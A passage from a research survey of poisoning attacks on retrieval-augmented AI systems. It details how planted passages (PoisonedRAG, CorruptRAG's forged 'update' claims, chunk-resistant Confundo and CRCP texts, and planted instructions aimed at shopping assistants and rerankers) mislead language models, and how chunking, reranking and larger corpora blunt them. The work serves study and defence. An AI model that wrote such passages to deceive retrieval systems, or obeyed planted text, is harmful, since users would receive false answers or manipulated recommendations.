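In Zou and colleagues' test, one planted passage succeeded 48% of the time on Natural Questions. From that rate, the formula predicts 73%, 86% and 93% for two, three and four passages, close to the measured 76%, 84% and 90%. On HotpotQA it overestimates, predicting 79%, 90% and 96% against a measured 64%, 78% and 88%. The close fit on Natural Questions may be partly luck, because passages about the same question tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the actual success rate, while each added passage also replaced a genuine one, which raises it.

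Dahal and Xiong came closer to separating the two advantages by having the system retrieve ten passages instead of five. The counts below are for Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA.

| Planted per question | Passages retrieved | Room for genuine passages | Replies with the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| One | 10 | 9 | 59 |
| Five | 10 | 5 | 78 |
| Five | 5 | 0 | 96 |

With five planted passages and five retrieved, every passage the model received was false. With five planted and ten retrieved, the model also received about as many genuine passages as in the one-passage test, and the attack succeeded 78 times. So the extra planted passages account for about half of the rise from 60 successes to 96, and the loss of the genuine passages accounts for the other half. If each planted passage had an independent chance of success, five would have produced about 99 successes, not 78,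 so the attack must have failed with five planted passages on many of the questions where it failed with one. The longer prompt does not explain the lower count with ten retrieved, since a single planted passage succeeded equally often with five retrieved and with ten.

Zou and colleagues found the same tendency at a larger scale. When their system retrieved 50 passages, five planted ones made up about a tenth of the total, and the attack succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA.

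The one-passage results also suggest that genuine evidence matters. HotpotQA marks which passages support the correct answer, and Dahal and Xiong grouped their 100 questions by how many of these passages were in the top five alongside the planted one.

| Supporting passages in the top five | Questions | Replies with the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 10 (48%) |
| Some | 57 | 31 (54%) |
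| None | 22 | 19 (86%) |

The attack did much better when no supporting passage was present. Having all the supporting passages protected against the attack hardly better than having some of them, though with only 21 questions the difference is uncertain. The researchers did not assign questions to these groups at random, and questions with poorly retrieved support may be harder for the model even without the attack.

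### Counting the successes

The 60 successes with one planted passage on HotpotQA include replies that the attack did not cause and replies that did not endorse the target answer. Dahal and Xiong counted the same Llama 3 8B outputs in several ways. "Newly induced" means the target answer was absent with a clean collection and present after poisoning.

| Replies out of 100 | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
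|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the target answer | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Contain it with a clean collection | 17 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Newly induced | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| Newly induced, and gone when the planted passages are deleted | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |
| Judge finds endorsement | 35 | 77 | 42 | 59 |
| Judge uncertain | 9 | 10 | 11 | 25 |

With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the target answer appeared for 60 questions. For 14 of them it had already appeared without an attack, so 46 were new. When the researchers deleted the planted passage, 45 of those 46 disappeared, which is good evidence that the passage caused them. The correction for answers that appear without an attack is much smaller on Natural Questions, where there were only two.

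Deleting the passage shows whether it made the target answer appear, but not whether the model endorsed that answer. The 35 HotpotQA replies in which the judge found endorsement may not all be among the 45, because the model may have endorsed some target answers even without the attack. The planted passage therefore caused the model to endorse the target answer in at most 35 replies, or 44 if every uncertain reply was an endorsement.

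On HotpotQA, string matching also overstated how close one passage came to the success of five. One passage had 63% as many successes as five when counted by string matching, but only 45% as many when counted by judged endorsement.

On Natural Questions, a single passage produced about 70% as many successes as five under either rule. However, the judge was uncertain about 25 of the five-passage replies and 11 of the one-passage replies, so the gap in endorsement could be from 6 to 42 replies, depending on how these are counted.

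String matching can overcount successes even when few or no genuine passages remain. With five planted passages on Natural Questions, string matching counted 92 successes and the judge counted 59. The judge's total would be 84 even if all 25 uncertain replies were endorsements. Zou and colleagues, also using five passages, found closer agreement between string matching and human readers, but they tested other models.

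### A planted passage that needs a genuine one

Genuine passages have so far worked against the attacker, but Dahal and Xiong also tested an attack that tries to use them. In their split-knowledge test, the planted passage supplies only part of the false conclusion, and the model has to combine it with a genuine passage to reach the target answer. For Chicago Fire, the attacker might write that episode lists leave out one episode of season 4, without giving a total. The model would then have to find the figure of 23 in a genuine passage and add one.

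To see which passages mattered, the researchers ran the model on four versions of each prompt. Here A is the genuine passage, B is the planted one, and H is everything else the retriever returned:

- A + B + H
- A + H
- B + H
- H

A case counted as strict only if the target answer appeared with A + B + H and with none of the other three. The table gives the results for 311 HotpotQA questions.

| Retriever and model | Target answer, clean | Target answer, poisoned | Planted passage enough alone | Strict cases |
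|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 8B | 10 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama 3 8B | 8 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 18 | 14 | 0 |

The attack rarely worked, and when it did, the planted passage was usually enough on its own, contrary to the attack's design. Retrieval was one obstacle, as both A and B reached the top five for only 149 of the 311 questions with Contriever and Llama 3 8B. Even among those 149, only 7 (about 5%) were strict cases.

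The larger model produced no strict cases, although a single ordinary PoisonedRAG passage misled it almost as often as it misled the smaller model. On this evidence, a single passage works best when it gives the whole false answer. The test used one question set and one way of dividing the information, so a better division might be more effective.

### Whether better writing closes the gap

Dahal and Xiong compared one passage with five only for PoisonedRAG. A single CorruptRAG or DenialRAG passage, which also discredits the other sources, might work as well as five PoisonedRAG passages. A fair test would compare the two on the same model, with the same questions and scoring, but none of these papers reports one.

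In Zhang and colleagues' original test on GPT-4o-mini, one CorruptRAG passage succeeded at least 92% of the time, so extra passages could have added at most 8 percentage points. One PoisonedRAG passage succeeded only 69% to 83% of the time, so better writing must have closed at least half of any gap between one passage and several. The test did not include attacks with several passages, so it does not show how large that gap was.

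The later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues seems to supply the missing arm. It used the same model and retriever, and GPT-4o-mini again judged the replies. The benchmark's retrieval scores show that it planted several passages per question, probably five. The scores are F1-scores, which combine the share of retrieved passages that were planted (precision) with the share of planted passages that the system retrieved (recall):

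F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the retriever returns five passages, an attack that plants only one has a precision of at most 1/5, so its F1 cannot exceed 0.33 even with a recall of 1. PoisonedRAG, which plants several passages per question, had an F1 of 0.96 on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Planted | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | One | 69% | 83% | 69% |
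| PoisonedRAG | Probably five | 62% | 81% | 81% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | One | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | Probably five | 89% | 100% | 76% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | One | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | Probably five | 88% | 99% | 96% |

The table is poor evidence about the gap between one passage and five. It shows one CorruptRAG passage beating five PoisonedRAG passages on every question set, but it also shows several passages doing worse than one of the same kind in about half of the pairs, which the number planted is unlikely to explain. The benchmark used different target questions and cosine similarity instead of the dot product, and either could have lowered its results. The comparison within the benchmark is sounder. With several passages planted for both attacks, CorruptRAG still did much better than PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and HotpotQA,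 so good writing helps even when the attacker can plant more than one passage.

Zheng and colleagues offer a partial comparison for GPT-3.5. They planted a single passage because, they report, five PoisonedRAG passages succeeded 100% of the time, which left no differences to measure. They also argue that a system could group the five by similarity and merge them into one. A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 59% of the time on HotpotQA, 56% on Natural Questions and 47% on MS-MARCO. A single planted instruction succeeded 100%, 98% and 88% of the time, respectively, close to the 100% reported for five PoisonedRAG passages. However, the instruction was meant to insert a harmful link, not to change a factual answer. It also succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, where a single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 49% to 62% of the time.

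Two other attacks were strong at their smallest budget but improved with a larger one. The attack in *MIRAGE* (2025) does not target a question known in advance. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, raising the budget from one document to five increased its success rate from 78% to 90% when it targeted individual facts, and from 47% to 54% when it targeted whole documents. The retriever returned five passages throughout, and everything else stayed the same. These gains of 12 and 7 points are much smaller than PoisonedRAG's on HotpotQA, but the models and questions also differ.

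*InceptionRAG* (2026) reports success rates above 91% on Natural Questions and 92% on HotpotQA at what it calls a count of one. Its smallest unit is a pair of documents that work together, so this is not a single-document attack. On MS-MARCO, adding four more documents of one type to the pair raised success from 84% to 97%.

Better writing clearly helps a single poisoned passage when the genuine evidence stays in place. For example, AuthChain's authority cues kept false documents effective even when correct ones outnumbered them. It remains unknown how much more effective five such passages would be against a model that often resists one. Testing GPT-4o-mini cannot settle this, because a single CorruptRAG passage already misleads it almost every time. Zhurekbay and colleagues' questions for GPT-4o would be a better test, since CorruptRAG's rewritten version succeeded against that model only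 44% of the time on Natural Questions.

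## Corpora, chunking and reranking that stop a lone passage

Most tests so far have made it easy for the planted text to reach the model. The researchers added it to the collection as a ready-made passage, few genuine passages answered the same question, and the retriever's top five passages went straight into the prompt. A working system may hold many pages on the subject, usually splits long documents into chunks before storing them, and often uses a reranker to choose among the retrieved passages.

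### More passages with the correct answer

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues built expanded versions of five question sets by adding texts that give the correct answer and closely match the question. Most attacks worked well on the original sets but did worse on the expanded ones.

Extra correct passages can push the planted one out of the top five, and any retrieved alongside it contradict it. How much the contradiction matters depends on what the planted passage says. When Zhang and colleagues added correct passages in their CorruptRAG experiments, the success rate fell from 69% to 14% for PoisonedRAG but only from 97% to 80% for CorruptRAG's fixed wording.

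This is what the two designs would lead one to expect, because CorruptRAG's dismissal applies to every passage that gives the correct answer.

The result also helps to explain why CorruptRAG did about as well with 30 retrieved passages as with five. In an ordinary collection, most of the additional passages are on the right subject but don't answer the question, so they add little evidence against the false claim. An operator who wants genuine text to protect against the attack needs more passages that contain the correct answer, not just a larger top-k. Such passages are easy to find for a famous fact, but a company wiki may have only one page that gives a particular figure, which leaves little evidence against a single false passage.

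### Larger collections

A bigger collection also helps, though less than one might expect. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one document per question in collections of different sizes. The attack takes the genuine passage that ranks first for the question and swaps words while keeping the passage close to the question and limiting its perplexity. The swaps require the retriever's parameters. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim. The table gives the results on Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B, with success scored by a judge.

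| Passages in the collection | Planted passage in the top ten | Judged success |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

When the collection was made 210 times larger, the planted passage's top-ten retrieval rate fell by 12 points and the attack's success rate fell by 18. If success had fallen only in proportion to the top-ten rate, it would still have been about 51% at 21 million passages. Qian suggests that the larger collections supplied more genuine text to compete with the planted passage inside the prompt. Alternatively, the passage may have dropped out of the top five, which the model received, faster than it dropped out of the top ten.

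Small test collections therefore make attacks look stronger, and collection size varies widely across the studies. *One Shot Dominance* searched the full public collections, as did the main CorruptRAG tests. Qian's main results come from a 361,000-passage subset for Natural Questions but from all 8.8 million passages for MS-MARCO, where the attack still succeeded 54.8% of the time. Some of ToxicRAG's tests had little more than a hundred genuine passages, far fewer than the smallest collection in the table.

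### Where the cuts fall

Operators split long documents into chunks because one vector represents a short text better than a long one, and because prompts have limited room. A common method cuts the text after a fixed number of words or tokens, wherever that falls.

An attacker might hide a PoisonedRAG passage in the middle of a long page about television. If chunking splits the passage just after the copied question, one chunk contains the question but no answer, and the next contains the 24-episode claim without the question meant to attract the retriever. The attack may still succeed with the second chunk alone. When Zou and colleagues tested claims without the question, the retriever found about half of them on Natural Questions and nearly all on HotpotQA. Splitting the claim itself disrupts the attack more, because it may leave neither chunk with the target answer.

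The chance of a cut depends mainly on length. If the planted text is L tokens long, the pieces are C tokens long, and the text begins at a random point in the page, then

P(cut) = (L − 1) / C, as long as L is no greater than C

If a system splits documents every C tokens, a poisoned text of L tokens is cut with probability of about (L − 1)/C. A 40-token text in a system with 128-token pieces is therefore cut about 30% of the time, and a text longer than 128 tokens is always cut. Many systems overlap neighbouring pieces, which makes it more likely that one piece contains the whole text. A short document that stands alone is not cut.

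Chunking most weakens attacks that rely on elaborate persuasion. A DenialRAG passage can be 100 words long and a ToxicRAG story 220, and splitting either may separate the reason for rejecting the correct answer from the target answer. The standard tests don't measure this effect because their collections are already divided into passages and the planted text is added whole, as another passage.

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on systems that split documents into 128-token pieces and gave the model the top three. With Llama 3 8B and questions about the Harry Potter books, AuthChain succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 76% to 85% for the same model in the original AuthChain tests. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words, or roughly 150 tokens, so most could not have fitted into one piece. The questions, retriever and number of passages also differed, so the drop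 can't be attributed entirely to chunking. But some of the older attacks did better with larger pieces, as expected if splitting the texts was part of the problem.

Rewording the question also weakened attacks far more in this system than in AuthChain's own paraphrasing test. The older attacks lost another 40% to 50% here, whereas AuthChain lost only two or three points on average in its test. This may be because a fragment exceeds the similarity needed for retrieval by a smaller margin than a whole passage does.

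Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tried to measure the damage from cutting directly. For each planted document they calculated

signal retention = highest retrieval score of any one piece / retrieval score of the whole document

With pieces of 128 characters (about 20 words), the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. With pieces of 512 characters it was about 0.71.

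These figures are hard to reconcile with PoisonedRAG as Zou and colleagues built it. A passage for the running example would be about 230 characters long, so a 512-character piece could hold all of it and retention would be 1. Even at 128 characters, the first piece would contain the whole copied question and should match it about as well as the full passage does. The test probably used different documents from the originals. The measure also covers only retrieval, and splitting may hurt the attacker more by producing a piece that is easily retrieved but no longer contains the answer.

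### One document as several passages

Two attacks are designed to survive chunking. For one of them, Confundo, Hu and colleagues train a small language model to write planted texts of at most 40 tokens. During training, they split each text at a random point, score each part as if it were the whole attack, and reward the model for the better part, so it learns to write texts that still work when the other part is missing.

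In their published example, the question is which house now has the Quaffle, a ball in the Harry Potter sport of Quidditch, and the target answer is Slytherin. The planted text is three short sentences that each name Slytherin, so a single chunk boundary can split only one of them.

Confundo succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain. Without training to handle cuts to its text and reworded questions, Confundo's success rate against Llama 3 8B fell to 59%. The retriever still found 91% of the poisoned texts, down from 100%, which alone would have lowered the success rate only to about 80%. Most of the drop therefore came after retrieval, when the model read a text that no longer made the claim clearly enough.

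Nie and colleagues instead write a longer document. Their attack, CRCP, builds it from passages that each mention the question's subject and lead to the target answer, so that any one of them can be enough for the attack. The attacker optimises the document over several chunk sizes and randomly shifts the chunk boundaries. Median signal retention was 0.81 with 128-character chunks and 0.95 with 512-character chunks.

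Smaller chunks make CRCP less effective. In the full system, it succeeded roughly 80% to 86% of the time with the smallest chunks, against about 90% or more with the largest. It did about 10 points worse again with small chunks when the system used late chunking, in which the encoder processes the whole document before dividing it, so that each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text.

A document of this kind counts as one towards the poison budget but can supply several poisoned passages. If a 500-word document gives 24 as the number of episodes in every 100 words, a system that splits documents into 100-word pieces stores five planted passages. All five could reach the model, which is effectively PoisonedRAG's original setting. A CRCP success rate should therefore be compared with that of a lone CorruptRAG passage only if a single piece of the document reached the prompt. Limiting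 each document to 100 words, as Zhurekbay and colleagues do, guards against this better than limiting the number of documents.

One document can also carry texts targeting many questions. Hu and colleagues put Confundo texts on the homepage of an invented academic, as a way for site owners to protect their pages from unauthorised copying. A retrieval system that had copied the page could answer 40 questions about the person before the texts were added, but only two afterwards. The texts only had to make the system answer wrongly, which is easier than making it give a chosen answer.

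### How a reranker reads a passage

The retriever's encoder turns each passage into a vector in advance, before any question is asked. The usual reranker is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage together and returns a relevance score. Because it can compare every word of the question with every word of the passage, it can detect in the running example that a passage about season 3, or about the cast of season 4, doesn't answer the question, even if its vector is close to the question's. A cross-encoder has to run again for every pair of question and passage, so the system uses it only on the retriever's best candidates and passes the few that score highest to the language model.

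Like the retriever, a cross-encoder doesn't check whether a passage is true. A fluent forgery stating that season 4 has 24 episodes directly answers the question, so a good reranker should score it well. The reranker is more likely to rank down texts that match the question's vector without answering it, such as strings of optimised gibberish or half of a longer passage that has been split.

### Reranking and false claims

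Qian tested how reranking affects a fluent false document. Some tests also used hybrid retrieval, which combines vector scores with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. The last column divides the success rate by the top-five rate, assuming that every success required the planted passage to be in the top five.

| System | Planted passage in the top five | Judged success | Success once in the top five |
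|---|---|---|---|
| Vector retrieval | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Vector retrieval and reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
| Hybrid retrieval | 68.1% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% |

The last column hardly changes. The reranker and the keyword search protected the system by keeping the passage from reaching the model, but a passage that did reach it was about as persuasive as it was without them.

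Larger rerankers removed more of the planted passages, but with diminishing returns. The top-ten rate was 73% with a reranker of 22 million parameters, 69% with 33 million and 68% with 220 million. The largest reranker took 340 milliseconds per question, compared with 120 milliseconds for the smallest.

Qian also gave the attacker a reranker from the same family as the target system's and included its score in the optimisation. Judged success rose from 46.8% to 51.2%, recovering a little under half of the loss from reranking, while the time per document rose from 15 minutes to 42. When the system also used hybrid retrieval, judged success rose less, from 41.5% to 44.1%.

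Nie and colleagues report a much larger effect. They compared a system that only retrieves with one that splits documents, retrieves and reranks. The table gives attack success rates on GPT-4o for the simple system, then the full one. The Joint-GCG attack optimises its text against the retriever and the answering model together.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
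| PoisonedRAG | 88% → 13% | 88% → 17% | 85% → 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% → 32% | 94% → 35% | 90% → 36% |
| CRCP | 93% → 92% | 93% → 92% | 90% → 89% |

On these numbers, an ordinary pipeline almost disarms PoisonedRAG.

The 75-point drop is surprising because a PoisonedRAG passage repeats the question and then answers it, and both should raise its cross-encoder score. With Qian's reranker, a fluent attack lost only 11 points.

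Several things could account for the gap. Nie and colleagues turned on chunking and reranking together, so the table doesn't separate their effects, and the odd retention figures suggest that chunking damaged their PoisonedRAG documents unusually badly. The paper doesn't state how large the collections were or how many documents were planted per question. PoisonedRAG's 88% in the simple system looks more like the result of several planted passages than of one.

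CRCP resists chunking and reranking, but it assumes generous access. The attacker optimises the text against an open reranker of the same general design as the target's, or can at least query a reranker for scores. When Nie and colleagues left the reranker's score out of the optimisation, success on Natural Questions fell from 92% to 56%. When they instead left out a term that keeps the words of each piece close to the question, it fell to 43%, yet they describe the reranker term as the most important. With only the retrieval score, success was 14%, about the same as PoisonedRAG's.

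Hu and colleagues found that reranking made little difference. AuthChain's success rate was 55% with a reranker and 54% without, and Confundo's was 78% with one and 88% without. Their reranker seems to have changed only the order of the retrieved passages. If it dropped none of them, it could not do what Qian's did, and "reranking" refers to two different safeguards.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026) agrees with Nie and colleagues that reranking can greatly weaken earlier attacks. It introduces an attack that makes very small changes to a readable false document to help it past the reranker, and this attack can still work with a single document.

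### Planted instructions at the same stages

Instructions fare differently from false claims, partly because some rerankers can follow instructions. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who edit an existing product page, rather than add a new one, to make a shopping assistant recommend the product. The attack succeeds if the product appears among three recommendations. No one has to believe a false fact, so the success rates are not comparable with those above.

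The retriever passed ten products to the reranker, which passed five to the answering model. The researchers attacked the product that the reranker had originally ranked tenth, across 200 searches for each of two retrievers. The last column shows the success rate when they skipped retrieval and put the edited page directly among the ten.

| Kind of edit | Reached the reranker | Reached the model | Recommended | Recommended, retrieval skipped |
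|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to override the task | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| Text refined by a language model (average of three attacks) | 92% | 57% | 47% | 54% |
| Optimised tokens (average of three attacks) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

The fixed instruction lost the most effectiveness at retrieval because it was unrelated to the product and weakened the page's match with the search. Earlier studies missed this loss because they gave the edited page directly to the model. The optimised tokens failed at the reranker, whether or not the page had to be retrieved first.

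The refined texts remained effective because they stayed on topic. One of the three attacks did slightly better with retrieval than without it, at 54% against 50%. Its texts repeated the shopper's search several times, which raised the page in the retriever's ranking for the same reason that copying a question does.

The reranker in this study was a language model, Qwen3-8B, rather than a cross-encoder. It read all ten products and wrote out a new order, and a model used this way can obey an instruction hidden in one of the pages. In a test with a fixed set of ten products, adding the reranker raised average attack success by 16.5 points, and then cutting the list to five lowered it by only 4.6 points. A false claim benefits from this weakness only if it also includes an instruction, so the finding is more a warning about the choice of reranker than evidence about poisoned facts.

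### Earlier conversation and rival attackers

Earlier conversation seems to weaken attacks in much the same way as added correct passages. On GPT-3.5, related dialogue reduced AuthChain's success rate to between 54% and 61%, depending on the question set, and it weakened PoisonedRAG, a simpler attack, far more.

The tests described here give each question a single target answer, but two attackers could plant different answers to the same question, such as 24 and 25 episodes for Chicago Fire. Their passages would compete for places in the top five and contradict each other in the prompt. A denial of 23 does not discredit 25, so a rival's passage could be harder to overcome than a genuine one. If the model commits to a single number, at most one attack could succeed under judged endorsement, though both could count as successes under string matching.

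### Tests with commercial components

None of the experiments in this section attacked a product in public use. The closest ones used commercial components in a laboratory system. Qian took documents optimised against Contriever and rebuilt the index with two embedding models sold as a service. Judged attack success fell from 57.5% with Contriever to 39.8% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and 34.6% with Cohere's embed-v3.

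Confundo lost less of its effectiveness against unfamiliar targets. Its success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across a range of answering models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search engine from a popular open-source chatbot retrieved nearly all of its texts. It probably helped that Hu and colleagues had trained it against three retrievers at once, whereas Qian's attacker had trained against only one.

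A real product may also use information that the attacker cannot write. Yin and colleagues gave their system only titles and descriptions, but they point out that a shop's own assistant can also consider customer ratings, sales rank and brand reputation. These are much harder to forge than a paragraph of text.

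## Which models are misled, and what they already know

A planted passage that reaches the prompt can contradict both the genuine passages beside it and what the model learned in training. The usual names for these conflicts, given in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), are inter-context conflict and context-memory conflict. Both can occur at once in the running example, because the model may have learned in training that Chicago Fire season 4 had 23 episodes, and a genuine passage may give the same number. Most poisoning tests don't separate the two conflicts, so when a model resists an attack, it is hard to tell whether the correct answer came from training or from a genuine passage.

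### Why a system can't simply trust the model's memory

If a model always relied on its training when retrieved text contradicted it, neither a false passage nor a genuine update could ever override a fact it had learned, which would defeat much of the purpose of retrieval.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Without retrieval, twelve models gave the current answer for 88% to 100% of long-settled medical reversals, but for only 61% to 90% of recent ones. When six open models received an up-to-date document and an instruction to follow it, they corrected 97% to 100% of the errors they would have kept if they had relied on memory.

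The same tendency to follow documents caused errors when the document was out of date. A single outdated document overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's, even without an instruction to follow it. With the instruction, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

The operator's instructions had an even larger effect in a test by Jeripity Venkata (2026, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*). Five models received 100 questions, each with a false sentence. When instructed to use only the document, they always gave the false answer. When instructed to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

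Some models can therefore ignore a passage when instructed to, but they would presumably ignore a genuine correction too. Retrieval prompts usually direct models to use the passages. PoisonedRAG, for instance, used a prompt that instructed the model to answer from them.

### Five attacks on eight models

In August 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five one-passage attacks on a cheaper group of models (Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) and a frontier group (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash). The table gives the average success rates across the three question sets, scored by string matching.

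| Attack | Cheaper group | Frontier group | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenialRAG | 83.5% | 53.2% | 30.3 |
| AuthChain | 73.9% | 49.3% | 24.6 |
| Planted instruction | 77.8% | 57.8% | 20.0 |
| PoisonedRAG | 54.7% | 42.8% | 11.9 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 76.5% | 64.7% | 11.8 |

Every attack was less successful against the frontier group. The ranking also changed, with DenialRAG dropping from first to third and CorruptRAG moving into first.

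The two groups differ in size, age and vendor. GPT-4o is in the frontier group although it is older than GPT-5-mini, and only the cheaper group has models from Mistral and Meta. Among the five OpenAI models alone, DenialRAG still drops the most, from 79% to 54%, while CorruptRAG drops from 78% to 70%. The vendor mix therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but the effects of size and age can't be separated.

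The averages also hide large differences within each group.

| Model | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG, rewritten | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 37% | 52% | 52% |

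### Newer and larger models

All five attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.2 than against the older GPT-4o on all three question sets. The planted instruction succeeded 91% to 99% of the time against GPT-5.2, more often than against any other model. It succeeded much less often against GPT-5.5, but CorruptRAG's update claims still succeeded 69% to 91% of the time against that model, compared with 31% to 44% for DenialRAG's denials.

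DenialRAG beat PoisonedRAG, which only asserts the false answer, by 9 to 34 points on seven of the eight models. On GPT-5.5, DenialRAG scored 40% and PoisonedRAG 41%, so adding a denial seems not to make the attack more persuasive to that model.

String matching makes models that tend to discuss both answers look easier to mislead than they are. This probably doesn't explain CorruptRAG's success on GPT-5.2, because the attack also did well in the judged PURPOSE tests, which included that model. There are no similar tests to confirm the 91% to 99% figures for planted instructions.

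Zhao and colleagues measured judged endorsement in four open models, including two from the Llama 3 family that differ mainly in size. The table shows averages across the three question sets.

| Model | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | AuthChain | CorruptRAG, rewritten | MONOLOGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 51% | 51% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 32% | 48% | 65% | 68% |
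| Gemma 4 12B | 33% | 35% | 56% | 57% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 48% | 55% | 43% | 53% |

The 70B Llama resisted planted instructions much better than the 8B one, but it resisted PoisonedRAG and AuthChain only slightly better, and CorruptRAG succeeded more often against it than against the 8B model. Ahmed and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from size. When the models were instructed to follow the document, an outdated medical document overturned 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's correct answers and 66% of the 8B version's. In software, the figures were 17% for the 70B model and 29% for the 8B.

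Neither attack comparison includes an Anthropic model. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *CamoDocs* that an attack that hides false text among harmless text had a success rate of 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 62% on GPT-5.4-mini. That attack may use more than one document, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often a single passage would succeed.

### Whether an update is harder to check than a denial

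Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that stronger models check claims against memory. This would expose a document that denies the correct answer, and the check may be easier if the document names that answer. But a model can't rule out from memory alone that the answer changed after training.

This is plausible, but the group averages support it less than they seem to. Without GPT-5.5, the frontier averages would be 58% for DenialRAG and 61% for CorruptRAG. DenialRAG did better than CorruptRAG on GPT-4o and about as well on DeepSeek-V4-flash. Many of the target facts, including the Chicago Fire episode count, can't change, so a model that checked carefully could reject a claim that they had recently changed as well.

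Ahmed and colleagues found that models are poor at working out whether a document still applies. For 50 reversals, they showed models the same old document with two different evaluation dates, one before the reversal and one after. They measured

applicability gap = P(old answer | document still valid) − P(old answer | document out of date)

A model that used the dates perfectly would score 1. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.12 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, their scores rose to 1.00 and 0.94.

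So these models rarely inferred from dates that a document was outdated, but they readily accepted a statement that it was. CorruptRAG forges such a statement to dismiss older sources. This could work because models follow such statements, whether or not they first compare them with what they learned in training. Both models are older than GPT-5.5, though, and may behave differently from it.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison than CorruptRAG did with its keyword deletions. They kept MONOLOGUE's invented story about a corrected record and varied whether the passage accepted the old answer as the established one or denied it outright. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the passage accepted the old answer and 73% when it denied it. There were 15 questions where only the accepting version succeeded and 6 where only the denying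 version did, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.078). Without the story, the rates were 65% and 64%. These results are little evidence for or against the proposed explanation, which concerns stronger models.

A direct test would use questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval, and pairs of passages that differ only in whether they deny the old answer or call it outdated. It would also vary the date of the alleged change. If the explanation is right, a strong model should reject a change dated well before its training ended, because a real change should have appeared in its training data, and accept one dated afterwards. Passages that deny the old answer should be equally ineffective with either date. The prompt should contain no genuine passages, so that only the model's memory could contradict the planted one.

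### How well the model knows the fact

Jeripity Venkata tested whether famous facts are harder to override, as one might expect because they appear more often in training data. The test used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, divided into three groups by their subjects' Wikipedia page views.

When a false sentence simply preceded the question, most models gave the false answer about as often for famous subjects as for obscure ones. GPT-5.5 did so 99% of the time for both the most obscure and the most famous subjects. Only Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer much less often for famous subjects, with a rate of 95% for the most obscure and 72% for the most famous.

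A subject's fame mattered more when the model had answered the question in an earlier turn and then received a source that contradicted its answer. GPT-5.5 was misled 95% of the time on obscure subjects and 71% on famous ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was misled 95% and 72% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 95% for both. An ordinary retrieval system supplies the passages with the question, before the model has answered, so it is closer to the version of the test in which fame gave little protection.

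Knowing the answer did not always help either. In another version, the prompt repeated the model's earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98% of the time, whether its earlier answer had been right or wrong. Llama 4 Maverick switched 57% of the time when it had been right and 83% when it had been wrong.

These results seem to conflict with Zhurekbay and colleagues' test, where a PoisonedRAG passage succeeded against GPT-5.5 only 41% of the time. The most likely reason is that Zhurekbay and colleagues' prompts also contained genuine passages, while Jeripity Venkata's contained only the false sentence.

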